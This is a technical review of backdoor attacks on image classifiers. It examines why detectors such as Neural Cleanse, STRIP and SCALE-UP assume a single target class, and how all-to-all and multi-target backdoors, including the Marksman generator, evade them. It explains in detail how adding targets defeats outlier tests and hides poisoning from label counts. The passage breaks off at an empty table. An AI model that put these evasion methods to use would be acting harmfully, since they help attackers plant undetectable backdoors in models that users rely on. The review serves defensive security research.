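Gu and colleagues described both single-target and all-to-all backdoors in a 2017 paper. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced what became one of the best-known backdoor detectors. It defined a backdoor as a hidden pattern that sends arbitrary inputs to "the same specific target label", which excludes all-to-all backdoors.

Their description of the attacker is a little broader. A model may have several "infected" labels, meaning classes that some trigger makes the model predict, as long as most labels are uninfected. They reason that attackers want to stay hidden and so are "unlikely to risk detection by embedding many backdoors into a single model". They offer no evidence for this, but their detector only works if most labels are uninfected, because it searches for the smallest trigger that leads to each class and flags a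 class whose trigger is far smaller than the others.

Other researchers assumed one target for convenience. In *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) write that they consider a single target class "for simplicity". Their defence, Cluster Impurity, sorts the training images of each class into groups with similar internal features. It then blurs the images and flags any group in which blurring changes many of the model's answers. It compares each group with a fixed threshold, so the procedure doesn't require a single target, and the assumption only narrowed the tests. One test used three source classes (airplane, automobile and horse), but all three had the same target, "bird".

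Researchers may also have thought that testing with one target covered narrower attacks. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* notes that an attacker may poison a single class pair and still end up with a network that sends triggered images of other classes to the same target. Through this effect, called collateral damage, a one-to-one backdoor can unintentionally become more like an all-to-one backdoor. The next-class rule should prevent this, because the training data link the trigger to a different target for each source class.

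That 2019 paper observed that most work on attacks and defences involved a single target. *BAN* (2024) says much the same and adds that this restriction limits the practical use of the defences.

### What the benchmarks include

Researchers usually test a new defence on published attacks with their published settings. The all-to-all versions of these attacks were easy to miss because *WaNet* and *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) both include theirs in an appendix. Large benchmarks and competitions differ in how far they go beyond a single target.

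The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022, used only all-to-one backdoors. The organisers trained 8,000 networks and chose each backdoor's target at random (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023, *The Trojan Detection Challenge*). In one track, entrants had to name the target class of a backdoored network, a question that has no single right answer for an all-to-all backdoor. In another, they had to build backdoors that detectors would miss, but the organisers specified the trigger and the target label, so entrants could not use an all-to-all mapping.

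The winning detector scored 99.98 per cent on AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Neural Cleanse scored 73.7 per cent. Both scores are for single-target backdoors only, so they are weak evidence of how either detector would rank models with several targets.

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, included a wider range of cases. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. Of the total, 6,790 were image classifiers. Some had up to four triggers, each with its own source class and target class. In others, one source class had two targets, so a red polygon might make the model label class 2 as class 3, while a blue one might make it label class 2 as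 class 4. The evaluators often put triggers on images from other classes and kept the correct labels, which counteracts collateral damage.

These are trigger-dependent backdoors with a few targets. None of the image triggers Reese and colleagues describe sends different source classes to different targets. A detector could therefore do well in TrojAI without ever having been run on an all-to-all model.

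BackdoorBench, a widely used software toolkit, is harder to classify. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists 20 attacks and sorts them by the attacker's powers, the kind of trigger and whether the poisoned images keep their true labels, but not by the number of targets. The list includes Marksman, whose triggers can lead to any class, but the all-to-all version of BadNets appears only in the review of earlier work. The paper defines the attack success rate as the share of poisoned samples assigned to "the target class", which suggests that one target is the normal case.

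Such choices spread quickly through benchmark defaults. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) compares 16 defences in 122,236 experiments and uses BackdoorBench's default settings for all eight attacks. The experiments vary the attack, network, dataset, poisoning rate and amount of clean data available to the defender, but not the number of targets. *BAN* tests all-to-all versions of three of the eight attacks, including WaNet and the input-aware attack.

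Convention is a good explanation for why later researchers kept to one target, but a weaker one for why the first defenders did, since they knew the BadNets paper and used its method in their own experiments.

### Did defenders ignore all-to-all attacks because they failed?

Wang, Tian and colleagues measured how attack success falls as the number of targets grows. They argue that defenders tended to overlook backdoors with one trigger and several targets because their success rates were low. At a poisoning rate of 0.2 per cent, the ten-target attack succeeded less than half of the time, which is a fair reason to worry about other attacks first.

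But many defenders did not test at such rates. In the BadNets experiments that Wang, Yao and colleagues ran for Neural Cleanse, altered images made up 10 to 20 per cent of the training data. All-to-all backdoors work well with that much poisoned data, as Gu and colleagues had shown on digits, so the experiments could have included one.

An attacker who controls training can also achieve much higher success rates. In 2020, the all-to-all version of the input-aware attack succeeded 98.5 per cent of the time on handwritten digits, 93.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 98.1 per cent on German traffic signs. Each figure is within about 1.3 percentage points of the model's clean accuracy, which is roughly the most an all-to-all backdoor can achieve. Low success rates can justify ignoring the weakest form of the attack, in which someone adds a few altered images to a dataset, but not all-to-all backdoors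 in general.

### What a defender gains from the assumption

If only one of a model's K classes is the target, the other K−1 provide a baseline for that network and dataset. A defender does not need to know in advance how large a trigger for "truck" should be, because it can be compared with the triggers found for "cat", "ship" and the other classes. The defender also does not need any clean models, which matters to a user who downloaded a model because training one was too expensive.

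If every class is a target, there are no non-target classes left for comparison. *MM-BD* (2022), which describes another detector that scores each class, acknowledges that an all-to-all attack affects all of the scores. For its all-to-all experiment, the paper instead compares the backdoored models with ten clean classifiers.

This is a good engineering reason to use an outlier test, but it is not evidence that attackers will choose only one target. An attacker who knows about the test has a reason to choose more than one.

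Computing time is another consideration. A defender who looks for one target per trigger runs one search for each class, K in total. To find a backdoor that affects only certain source classes, the defender can search each pair of source and target classes separately, which takes K(K−1) searches. Wang, Yao and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class on one graphics card for a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes. The table uses that speed to estimate times for other numbers of classes. Actual times would depend on the network and the images.

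| Classes | Searches by class | Time | Searches by pair | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.4 minutes | 90 | 22 minutes |
| 43 | 43 | 10 minutes | 1,806 | 7.3 hours |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.1 hours | 999,000 | 169 days |
| 1,283 | 1,283 | 5.2 hours | 1,644,806 | 278 days |

For more complicated face-recognition models with 2,622 classes, searching class by class could take up to 17 days. At that speed, searching every pair of source and target classes would take more than a century.

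Searching by pair of source and target classes would otherwise be useful against class-dependent backdoors, because it restores the comparison group. An all-to-all backdoor makes all K classes targets but uses only K of the K(K−1) pairs. With ten classes, it uses 10 of the 90 pairs, leaving 80 unaffected pairs for comparison. Searching by pair doesn't help against a trigger-dependent backdoor that targets every class, because that backdoor affects every pair.

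Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed searching each pair of source and target classes for backdoors that work only on some source classes. The search found the backdoor in a digit classifier with one affected pair. They also suggested that a divide-and-conquer method could reduce the extra computation from a factor of K to a factor of log K, but left testing this to future work.

The computation needed to search every pair of source and target classes is a serious obstacle for a classifier with a thousand classes. It does not justify leaving all-to-all backdoors out of experiments on MNIST or CIFAR-10, where much of the research takes place and only 90 short searches are needed.

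### Many triggers but one target in 2026

Recent work on models with several triggers often still assumes a single target class. *Combinatorial Lock for Trojan-Resilient AI Engines via Hash-Assisted Spectral Filtering* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a defence against models with up to nine triggers. *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (November 2026), by the same five researchers, deals with two to eight triggers. In both papers, every trigger leads to the same class.

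The researchers knew that a backdoor can have more than one target. The October paper describes the M-to-N attack of Hou and colleagues, which has several targets, and the introduction to the November paper mentions that different triggers may lead to different labels. But the researchers assume one target when they define the attack they will defend against.

Both defences find the main directions in which triggers shift the model's late features, then weaken the features along those directions while the model is in use. In the November version, the defender finds the directions using sample images that carry the triggers. Weakening the features along 18 directions reduced attack success rates from between 94.2 and 99.8 per cent to an average of 2.1 per cent.

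A single target probably makes this easier, because all triggers push images towards the same class. If each trigger had its own target, the defender might have to weaken more directions, which can reduce clean accuracy. In the November experiments, clean accuracy was 94.0 per cent with 18 directions, 92.0 per cent with 50 and 57.0 per cent with 100. An all-to-all trigger could be worse still, because the shift it needs depends on the class of the image. Neither paper tests these cases.

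The results also need some caution because the two papers report identical clean accuracies, to two decimal places, for all 126 combinations of network, poisoning rate and number of triggers that they share. Separate measurements of two different defences would be very unlikely to match in every case.

### Do more targets make a backdoor easier to notice?

The stealth argument of Wang, Yao and colleagues is plausible for a model with many triggers. Suppose a defender has a 10 per cent chance of discovering any one trigger, independently of the others. With n triggers, the chance of discovering at least one is

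1 − (1 − 0.1)^n

which is 10 per cent for one trigger and 65 per cent for ten. A single discovery may be enough for the user to reject the whole model. Reese and colleagues give a practical reason for restraint too. They describe TrojAI's maximum of four triggers per model as a compromise between the number of triggers and the risk of false positives from misclassification.

Extra targets give the defender more triggers to find when an attacker plants many separate backdoors. This argument does not apply to an all-to-all backdoor, which has a single trigger and a target that depends on the input's class.

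Even with many triggers, a user who checks only clean accuracy may notice nothing. When Wang, Yao and colleagues gave every class its own trigger, the classification accuracy of their digit, traffic-sign and smaller face-recognition networks did not fall. In the face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, the average attack success rate fell noticeably once more than 15.6 per cent of the classes had triggers, which weakens the attack but does not alert the user.

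Someone who inspects the training data may find several targets harder to spot than one. CIFAR-10, for example, has 5,000 training images per class. If an attacker puts the trigger on 250 images from each class and labels them all as one target, that class grows to 7,250 images, of which 31 per cent have false labels, and every other class shrinks to 4,750. Counting the labels would reveal the imbalance. Under the next-class rule, each class loses 250 images and gains 250, so all ten still have 5,000, and only 5 per cent of the labels in each are false.

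Wang, Tian and colleagues make a similar point about the finished model, arguing that errors spread over several classes are harder to detect because they look more like a model's natural errors. Consider 100 triggered images, ten from each of ten classes. A perfect single-target backdoor causes 90 errors, all with the same wrong label. A perfect all-to-all backdoor causes 100 errors, but each wrong label appears only ten times. Someone looking for one suspiciously common label would have less evidence of the all-to-all backdoor, even though it causes more errors.

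They did not measure this resemblance, though, and their attack is a doubtful example of it. Natural errors tend to confuse similar classes, such as cats and dogs. Their improved ten-target backdoor makes the model classify images of dogs that contain the trigger as airplanes, and images of cats that contain it as ships. Anyone who looked at the images would find these mistakes strange, even if the model did not predict any one label unusually often.

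The TrojAI results better support the general idea. Reese and colleagues found that when a network consistently misclassifies one class, it can be hard to tell a backdoor from bad training. False alarms of this kind were a major problem throughout the programme. Backdoor errors spread over many class pairs could be similarly hard to tell from ordinary mistakes, especially in a less accurate model.

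Checking for a skewed pattern of errors is not very reliable even when a backdoor has only one target. Wang, Yao and colleagues considered an earlier idea, checking whether a model's wrong answers lean towards a particular class, and found that it consistently failed on their backdoored traffic-sign network. Spreading the errors across classes therefore protects the attacker from a check that sometimes misses single-target backdoors anyway.

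The detector that relies on the stealth argument also provides the clearest evidence against it. When Wang, Yao and colleagues added triggers for more and more of the 43 traffic-sign classes, their outlier test had great difficulty detecting the backdoors once more than eight classes were targets, which gives an attacker who wants to escape that test a reason to add targets.

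## Why does searching for one abnormal class fail?

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign images from every other class to it. It flags the model if one class needs a far smaller change than the others. A backdoor with several targets can escape this comparison. If every class is the target of its own trigger, all the changes are small and none is unusual. If a single trigger sends different classes to different targets, no small change sends images of every class to the same target, so all the changes are large.

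### Searching for the smallest trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues assume that the defender has the finished model and some clean, correctly labelled images, but has never seen the trigger. They represent a possible trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask m. The pattern gives a colour for every pixel. The mask gives a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which determines how strongly the pattern covers the image there. If x is the original image, each pixel of the altered image is

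x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 0, the image stays as it was. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces it completely.

For each class t, the defender searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the clean images. The loss is small when the model f classifies the altered images as t. The term |m| is the sum of all the mask values, known as the L1 norm, and it measures the size of the trigger. The number λ sets how much size matters compared with success, and the procedure adjusts it during the search so that more than 99 per cent of the images end up in class t. The search uses gradient descent, so it finds a small trigger but not necessarily the smallest one.

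Wang, Yao and colleagues used a solid white square of four by four pixels, which has a size of 16, as the trigger in two classifiers. In the digit classifier, the search found a trigger of size 12.0 in the same corner as the square. In the traffic-sign classifier, it found one of size 14.7. The recovered triggers were slightly smaller because part of the square was enough to activate the backdoor.

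Neural Cleanse can detect a backdoor even when the trigger it recovers doesn't match the original. In two face-recognition models, the attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons. The search found triggers that looked quite different and were about a tenth of the original size. Neural Cleanse still detected both backdoors because its test uses only the size of the recovered trigger.

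The reasoning behind the test can be written as an inequality. Let δ(all→t) be the size of the smallest single change that takes images of every other class to t. If the attacker's trigger T already does this, then

δ(all→t) ≤ |T|

For a class that is not a target, the change has to override whatever the pictures show, which usually takes many more pixels.

### The anomaly index

The search gives one trigger size for each class. The defender then needs to decide whether the smallest is unusual, and does so in three steps:

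1. Find the median M of the sizes.
2. Find how far each size lies from M, and take the median of these distances. This is the median absolute deviation, or MAD.
3. Divide each class's distance from M by the MAD, multiplied by a constant.

For a class with trigger size s, the result is the anomaly index:

index = |s − M| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The test flags a class if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. Medians work well here because a single extreme value barely changes them, but would shift the average and inflate the standard deviation.

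Wang, Yao and colleagues tried the method on six models with one target each. All six had an index above 3, and their clean versions all stayed below 2.

The test can also flag classes that have no backdoor. In the face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it flagged 23 such classes as well as the real target. In a normal distribution, about 2.3 per cent of values lie more than two standard deviations below the middle, which would be about 29 classes in this model. *MM-BD*, which proposes a rival detector, later reported that Neural Cleanse flagged 13 of 30 clean CIFAR-10 models. An alarm is therefore weak evidence unless the test also identifies the correct class.

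### A worked example

The trigger sizes in this example are invented. A model has ten classes, and one of them is a target:

20, 92, 95, 97, 99, 101, 103, 106, 108, 111

The median is 100, halfway between 99 and 101. The sorted distances from it are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 6, 8, 8, 11 and 80, so the MAD is 5.5. The denominator is 1.4826 × 5.5 = 8.15, so the index of the small trigger is 80 / 8.15 = 9.8, and the test easily flags the model.

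The next table repeats the calculation with more small triggers. The third column is the denominator, 1.4826 times the MAD.

| Trigger sizes | Median | Denominator | Index of the small triggers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20; 92, 95, 97, 99, 101, 103, 106, 108, 111 | 100 | 8.2 | 9.8 | flagged |
| 18, 20, 22; 92, 95, 98, 100, 103, 106, 109 | 96.5 | 11.9 | 6.3 to 6.6 | flagged |
| 18, 20, 21, 22; 95, 98, 100, 103, 106, 109 | 96.5 | 16.3 | 4.6 to 4.8 | flagged |
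| 18, 19, 20, 21, 22; 96, 98, 100, 102, 104 | 59 | 58.6 | 0.6 to 0.7 | passes |
| 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24; 98, 100, 102 | 22.5 | 4.4 | at most 1.0 | passes |
| 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 25, 26, 27 | 22.5 | 3.7 | at most 1.2 | passes |

With three or four small triggers, the median still lies among the large ones, so the test works. With five, the median falls in the gap between the two groups. Every size is then about 40 away from the median, which makes the MAD so large that nothing counts as unusual. Lowering the cut-off would not help, because a cut-off low enough to catch an index of 0.7 would also flag the non-target class with size 92 in the first row, whose index is 1.0.

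When seven of the ten classes have small triggers, small triggers are normal. The three classes that are not targets now have indices of about 17 to 18, but the test does not flag them because it only checks for unusually small triggers. A defender could also check for unusually large triggers, but this would still miss the model in the last row, where all ten classes are targets and no trigger is unusually small or large.

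### Many triggers, each with its own target

The example fits a trigger-dependent backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested this case by planting triggers with different colour patterns in one model and increasing the number of targets. The table shows the largest number of targets at which they could still detect the backdoors.

| Task | Classes | Targets detected | Share of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
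| Handwritten digits | 10 | 3 | 30.0% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 8 | 18.6% |
| Faces, smaller dataset | 65 | 24 | 36.9% |
| Faces, larger dataset | 1,283 | 375 | 29.2% |

The test failed well before half of the classes were targets. In the invented example, the small triggers are so much smaller than the others that they stand out until the median reaches the gap between the two groups. Real trigger sizes vary more, so the index has less room to fall before the test fails.

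If trigger sizes for innocent classes follow a normal distribution and every target's trigger is three standard deviations smaller than their average, a single target among 43 classes has an index of about 2.9. With eight targets, the median falls by 0.3 standard deviations and the MAD grows by about a third, so the index drops to 2.0, which is the cut-off. Real sizes may not follow this distribution, but the result matches the limit of eight for traffic signs.

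The search still recovered the correct trigger for every target after the outlier test had failed. These triggers were all smaller than those of the non-target classes, but comparing each class with the median no longer revealed which classes were targets.

Wang, Yao and colleagues therefore suggest that a cautious defender check whether the recovered triggers look suspicious. The defender can then "patch" every class by adding the recovered triggers to some clean images, keeping the correct labels and training the model a little further on them. When all 43 traffic-sign classes were targets, patching reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83 per cent.

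The fix depends on the search finding something close to the real triggers. A person can recognise a compact coloured square, but may see nothing odd in a pattern that resembles noise. Patching every class also rules out a shortcut that Wang, Yao and colleagues use for large models, because the shortcut does not produce a finished trigger for every class. They stop all the searches early, then finish only those for the 100 classes with the smallest triggers and another 100 chosen at random. This cut the time for the model with 1,283 classes from 5.2 hours to 1.3.

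Multiple triggers cause the search much less trouble when they all lead to the same target. Wang, Yao and colleagues gave the traffic-sign model nine triggers, each a white square in a different position, all with one target. That class still stood out. Each run found and removed only one trigger at first, but after three rounds of detection and patching, all nine triggers succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time.

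### One trigger with different targets

A class-dependent backdoor defeats the search at an earlier stage. Let δ(s→t) be the size of the smallest change that takes images of class s to class t. A change that works on images of every class must also work on each class separately, so

δ(all→t) ≥ the largest δ(s→t) over all source classes s

The minimum size of the change depends on the source class that is hardest to send to t. With a single-target backdoor, the attacker's trigger works for every source class, so even the hardest one needs only a small change. With an all-to-all backdoor, the trigger sends only one source class to t, so the search must find a change that works for the others without the backdoor's help.

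In a ten-class model with the next-class rule, the attacker's trigger makes the model classify images of cats as "deer" but images of other classes as something else. If the defender searches for a trigger for "deer", the attacker's trigger works on only about one in nine of the images, far below the 99 per cent that the search requires. The search could in principle make every image look like a cat and then add the trigger, but the first step already takes a large change, so using the trigger makes the total change little or no smaller.

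The sizes should therefore resemble those of a clean model. If the target of size 20 in the first row of the invented example had size 90 instead, its index would be 1.2 and the model would pass.

Wang, Tian and colleagues measured the trigger sizes on CIFAR-10, using the small white square at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent. With one target, the trigger for that class was far smaller than the others. The sizes were fairly similar when there was more than one target, so no class stood out and the test classified the models as clean.

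The next table shows the attack success rates, in per cent and averaged over five runs, before and after Neural Cleanse, including its patching step.

| Number of targets | No defence | After Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 90.3 |
| 5 | 87.6 | 86.0 |
| 8 | 87.4 | 87.8 |
| 10 | 86.7 | 86.4 |

The row for two targets is the most informative. Two targets with separate triggers should be easy to detect among ten classes, since Wang, Yao and colleagues could detect three in their digit model. But when the two targets shared one trigger, Neural Cleanse had no effect. Eight of the ten classes were not targets, so a shortage of non-target classes for comparison cannot explain the failure. Neural Cleanse probably failed because neither target had an unusually small trigger.

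The results are less consistent when the attacker poisons fewer images. At a poisoning rate of 0.6 per cent, Wang, Tian and colleagues found that the two-target attack succeeded only 30.3 per cent of the time on average after Neural Cleanse, with a standard deviation of 29.9 percentage points between runs. The eight-target attack succeeded 73.8 per cent of the time and varied much less. They note that some defences occasionally succeed against two targets, but do not explain why. False alarms may be part of the reason, because any flagged model receives further training on clean images, which could damage a backdoor it has barely learned. Even so, a defence that works only in some runs gives the user little protection.

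The inequality above implies that a backdoor with few source classes should also be hard to find. Yet in the *MM-BD* experiments, the ordinary class-by-class search identified the correct target in 28 of 30 CIFAR-10 models with a BadNets trigger and a single source class, and in 29 of 30 when all nine other classes were sources.

This result is probably due to collateral damage, which can make a one-to-one backdoor behave like a single-target one. Collateral damage does not help the defender in this way against an all-to-all attack.

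### Marksman, a generator that can reach any class

*Marksman Backdoor* describes an attack that combines many targets with triggers that are hard to search for. A small network, the trigger generator, takes an image x and a class c and produces a faint pattern g(c, x) for that particular image. The attacker adds the pattern to the image:

T(c, x) = x + g(c, x)

The backdoored classifier f gives f(T(c, x)) = c for any image x and any class c the attacker chooses. Marksman is therefore a trigger-dependent backdoor with every class as a target, but the pattern for each target varies from image to image. The pattern can change each pixel by at most 0.05, which is 5 per cent of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the altered images look the same as the originals to a person.

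The researchers tested every image with every possible target except its true class. For comparison, they planted a separate visible patch for each class. The table shows average success rates (%) at two poisoning rates.

| Dataset | Classes | Marksman, 10% | Marksman, 50% | Patches, 10% | Patches, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 100 | 100 | 29.8 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 48.7 | 99.0 |
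| German traffic signs | 43 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 37.6 | 99.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.3 | 95.1 |

Marksman lowered clean accuracy by at most one percentage point. The patches lowered it by 2.2 to 5.8 points with half of the data poisoned.

We can't conclude much about trigger-dependent backdoors in general from the weak results for patches at 10 per cent poisoning, because Schneider and colleagues' random patches worked for 1,000 classes with far less poisoned data. The patches in the Marksman experiments were probably unusually ineffective because of details of the training, which exaggerates Marksman's advantage.

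Marksman normally requires control of training, but its generator also works on networks the attacker did not train. When the researchers used a finished generator to poison the training data for a new network, the attack succeeded at least 99.1 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, even if the new network had a different design. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2025) also can target any class by altering only the training data, and produces its triggers with a network trained on clean data.

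The Marksman researchers tried six defences:

| Defence | How it works | Result against Marksman |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | compares trigger sizes between classes | index below 2 on all datasets |
| STRIP | perturbs an input and checks whether the predictions stay unusually consistent | similar scores for clean and triggered images |
| Spectral Signature | looks for outliers among the internal features | no clear separation between clean and triggered images |
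| Fine-Pruning | deletes neurons that are inactive on clean images | clean accuracy fell more than attack success |
| Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) | retrains the model to imitate a copy that has had extra training on clean images | attack success fell to 6.9% on CIFAR-10 and 2.2% on traffic signs, but clean accuracy fell to 36.5% and 11.4% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) | deletes neurons that are especially sensitive to changes in their weights | attack success fell to 64.7% and 65.1%, with clean accuracy at 93.8% and 89.0% |

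ANP was partly effective on CIFAR-10, where it stopped about a third of the attacks while clean accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of its earlier level. *Marksman Backdoor*, however, concludes that ANP does not greatly reduce the attack's success and lowers clean accuracy more. Far too many attacks still succeeded on CIFAR-10 for a user to accept.

NAD removed the backdoor but also ruined the classifier's accuracy. This may have more to do with NAD's settings than with Marksman. *MM-BD* gave NAD the same share of clean data, 5 per cent of the training set, and its CIFAR-10 models with single-target backdoors kept a clean accuracy of 81 to 88 per cent.

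It is also unclear how much Marksman's success against Neural Cleanse depends on having many targets. Neural Cleanse searches for one fixed pattern that works on all images, but Marksman's pattern changes with each image. As *MM-BD* points out, an earlier attack with image-specific triggers could escape this kind of search with only one target. Marksman's patterns also spread over the whole image, and large triggers are a known weakness of Neural Cleanse. In the traffic-sign model of Wang, Yao and colleagues, a single-target backdoor escaped the outlier test once its white square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image.

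The researchers did not publish a fair comparison, which would use the same generator with only one permitted target. They accept that defences designed for a single target do not properly test their attack. The tests with an increasing number of fixed triggers and the trigger sizes on CIFAR-10 are therefore better evidence that multiple targets themselves cause the outlier test to fail.

### When there is no normal class left

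The same difficulty arises with measures other than trigger size. *MM-BD* scores each class by how far the model can be pushed to favour it over all the others, and looks for a class with an unusually high score. If every class is a target, no normal scores remain for comparison. *MM-BD* calls unsupervised anomaly detection "clearly an ill-posed problem" in this case. Unsupervised here means the defender has only the suspect model's scores and no examples of clean or backdoored models.

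The problem follows from the formula for the anomaly index. Every class keeps the same index if we change every trigger size s to a·s + b, where a is positive and b is any number. The median changes in the same way, so b cancels when we subtract the median. The distances and the MAD are both multiplied by a, so a cancels when we divide.

In the last row of the invented example, the sizes run from 18 to 27. Adding 80 to each gives sizes from 98 to 107, which could belong to a clean model. Both sets of sizes give the same indices, so no cut-off can separate the two models. A defender can tell them apart only by knowing in advance that a size of 20 is suspiciously small for this task.

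That knowledge has to come from outside the suspect model, for example from clean models for the same task. No single minimum size would work for every model, because the normal size depends on the data. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that untargeted classes tend to need larger triggers when a model has more classes, so they could detect triggers covering up to 39 per cent of the image in the face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, but only up to 18 per cent in the digit model.

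Knowing the normal size would help against a trigger-dependent backdoor, whose triggers are small. It would probably not help against an all-to-all backdoor, because the smallest change that sends every class to one target should be about as large as in a clean model. To detect an all-to-all backdoor, the defender needs to measure something else or search individual class pairs.

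## Why do checks on training data and inputs fail in some cases and hold in others?

Some defences judge individual images instead of whole classes. A defender may check whether the network learned a training image unusually fast, or whether its prediction for an incoming image stays the same after changes that would normally alter it. Both signs come from the shortcut that a network learns when a trigger always leads to the same class. A backdoor with a separate trigger for each target usually keeps this shortcut, so the checks can still work. With one trigger and several targets, the network also has to recognise the picture, so most of the checks become unreliable.

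### Images that the network learns too quickly

Anti-Backdoor Learning (2021) is for defenders who must train a model on data that may contain poisoned images. It assumes that the network fits those images early in training, before it has learned much about the ordinary ones. The defender sets aside the images with the lowest loss at that stage and later makes the network unlearn them by changing the weights to increase their loss.

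The defender does not have to find every poisoned image. Wang, Tian and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 by setting aside 1 per cent of the training set, or 500 images. At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, 2,500 images carry the trigger. With a single target, the network learns the same rule from all 2,500, so unlearning 500 of them can be enough to disable it.

"The Victim and the Beneficiary" (2023) starts from the same assumption, but uses the poisoned model to help train a clean one. Training consists of three warm-up epochs, 100 epochs of ordinary training and 50 of semi-supervised training. In the semi-supervised stage, the network learns from some images without using their labels, and a false label does no harm if the network never uses it.

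Both methods need the loss to separate poisoned images from clean ones. With ten targets and one trigger, the loss is higher on poisoned images than on clean ones, so the images with the lowest loss are mostly clean. Even 500 images chosen at random would include only about 25 with the trigger.

### Predictions that are too stable

Other checks alter an incoming image, or the network itself, and watch the prediction. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiply all the pixel values of an image by several factors, such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and cap the results at the maximum brightness. Predictions for clean images tend to change as the image gets brighter, while predictions for triggered images tend to stay the same. The score is

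SPC(x) = (number of factors n for which f(n·x) = f(x)) / (number of factors)

If four of the five brightened copies keep the original label, the score is 0.8. The defender rejects the image if its score is above a chosen threshold. The check needs only the model's output labels, so a customer who uses the model through an online service can run it.

Guo, Li and colleagues support the method with a proof for a simplified classifier that labels an image by comparing it with the training images and giving more weight to similar ones. As the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones, this classifier assigns every brightened triggered image to the target. In the proof, all poisoned images have the same label. In an all-to-all backdoor, images with the trigger have labels from every class, so similarity to the trigger does not favour any one label.

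Brightening can also turn the area around a white trigger white and so hide it. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, therefore change the network instead of the image. They multiply the learned numbers in its batch-normalisation layers by 1.5, starting from the last layer and working backwards. The defender adds layers until the network misclassifies more than 60 per cent of a small set of clean images, then makes five altered copies of the network, each with one more amplified layer than the one before. The score of an image is the average probability that the five copies give to its original label:

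PSC(x) = (p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4 + p_5) / 5

An image that scores above 0.9 counts as triggered. The defender needs access to the network's weights, but only about 100 clean images.

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) blend the incoming image with many clean images, one at a time. In their example, a model classifies any digit with a small square in the corner as 7. The predictions varied when they blended a clean 8 with other digits, but were always 7 when the 8 carried the square.

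They measure this with entropy, which is low when the model is confident in one class and high when it divides the probability among several. If the model gives class i the probability y_i, the entropy of that prediction is

H = −Σ y_i · log₂ y_i

STRIP's score is the average over the blends, and the defender sets the threshold using only clean images. In one CIFAR-10 model, clean images averaged 0.97. A threshold of 0.28 wrongly rejected 1 per cent of them and caught all 2,000 triggered images that Gao and colleagues tested.

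### Why triggered images start to look normal

A simplified model explains why these three checks get worse as the number of targets grows. Suppose the network always detects the trigger, recognises some class c in the altered image and outputs G(c), the target for that class. The altered image then keeps its label only if c and the original image's class share a target.

Suppose also that the alteration makes the network mistake the picture for one of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes at random, and that all the groups are the same size. The table shows how often the output would stay the same despite the mistake.

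| Targets | Source classes per target | Mistakes that leave the output unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 of 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 of 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 of 9 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 of 9 |

SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC detect triggered images by checking whether the classifier's prediction stays stable when pixel values (SCALE-UP) or model parameters (IBD-PSC) are scaled up. When the backdoor has one target, the prediction for a triggered image is perfectly stable. When it has ten, the prediction is exactly as stable as for the same image without the trigger, so neither method can distinguish the two.

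The same reasoning applies to STRIP. If a clean network assigns a blend of a cat and a truck probabilities of 0.5 for "cat" and 0.5 for "truck", the entropy is 1 bit. Under the next-class rule, the trigger changes these to 0.5 for "deer" and 0.5 for "airplane", and the entropy is still 1 bit. Entropy depends on the probabilities and not on which classes they belong to, so an ideal all-to-all backdoor leaves STRIP's score unchanged. A single-target backdoor would give nearly all the probability to one class and bring the entropy close to 0.

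The model simplifies real networks, in which an alteration may hide the trigger as well as the picture, and mistakes are not random. But it predicts that the checks' performance will decline gradually as targets are added, rather than fail suddenly at two, and the results for SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC show a gradual decline.

### Results with one to ten targets

Wang, Tian and colleagues tested six defences on the small-white-square backdoor in ResNet-18, at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent. With a single target, all six worked, reducing the attack success rate from 97.4 per cent to averages between 0.6 and 12.1 per cent. The next table shows the four that check training data or inputs, and leaves out Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning. Each figure is the average attack success rate after the defence, in per cent, over five runs, with the standard deviation.

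| Targets | No defence | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC | Victim and Beneficiary | Anti-Backdoor Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
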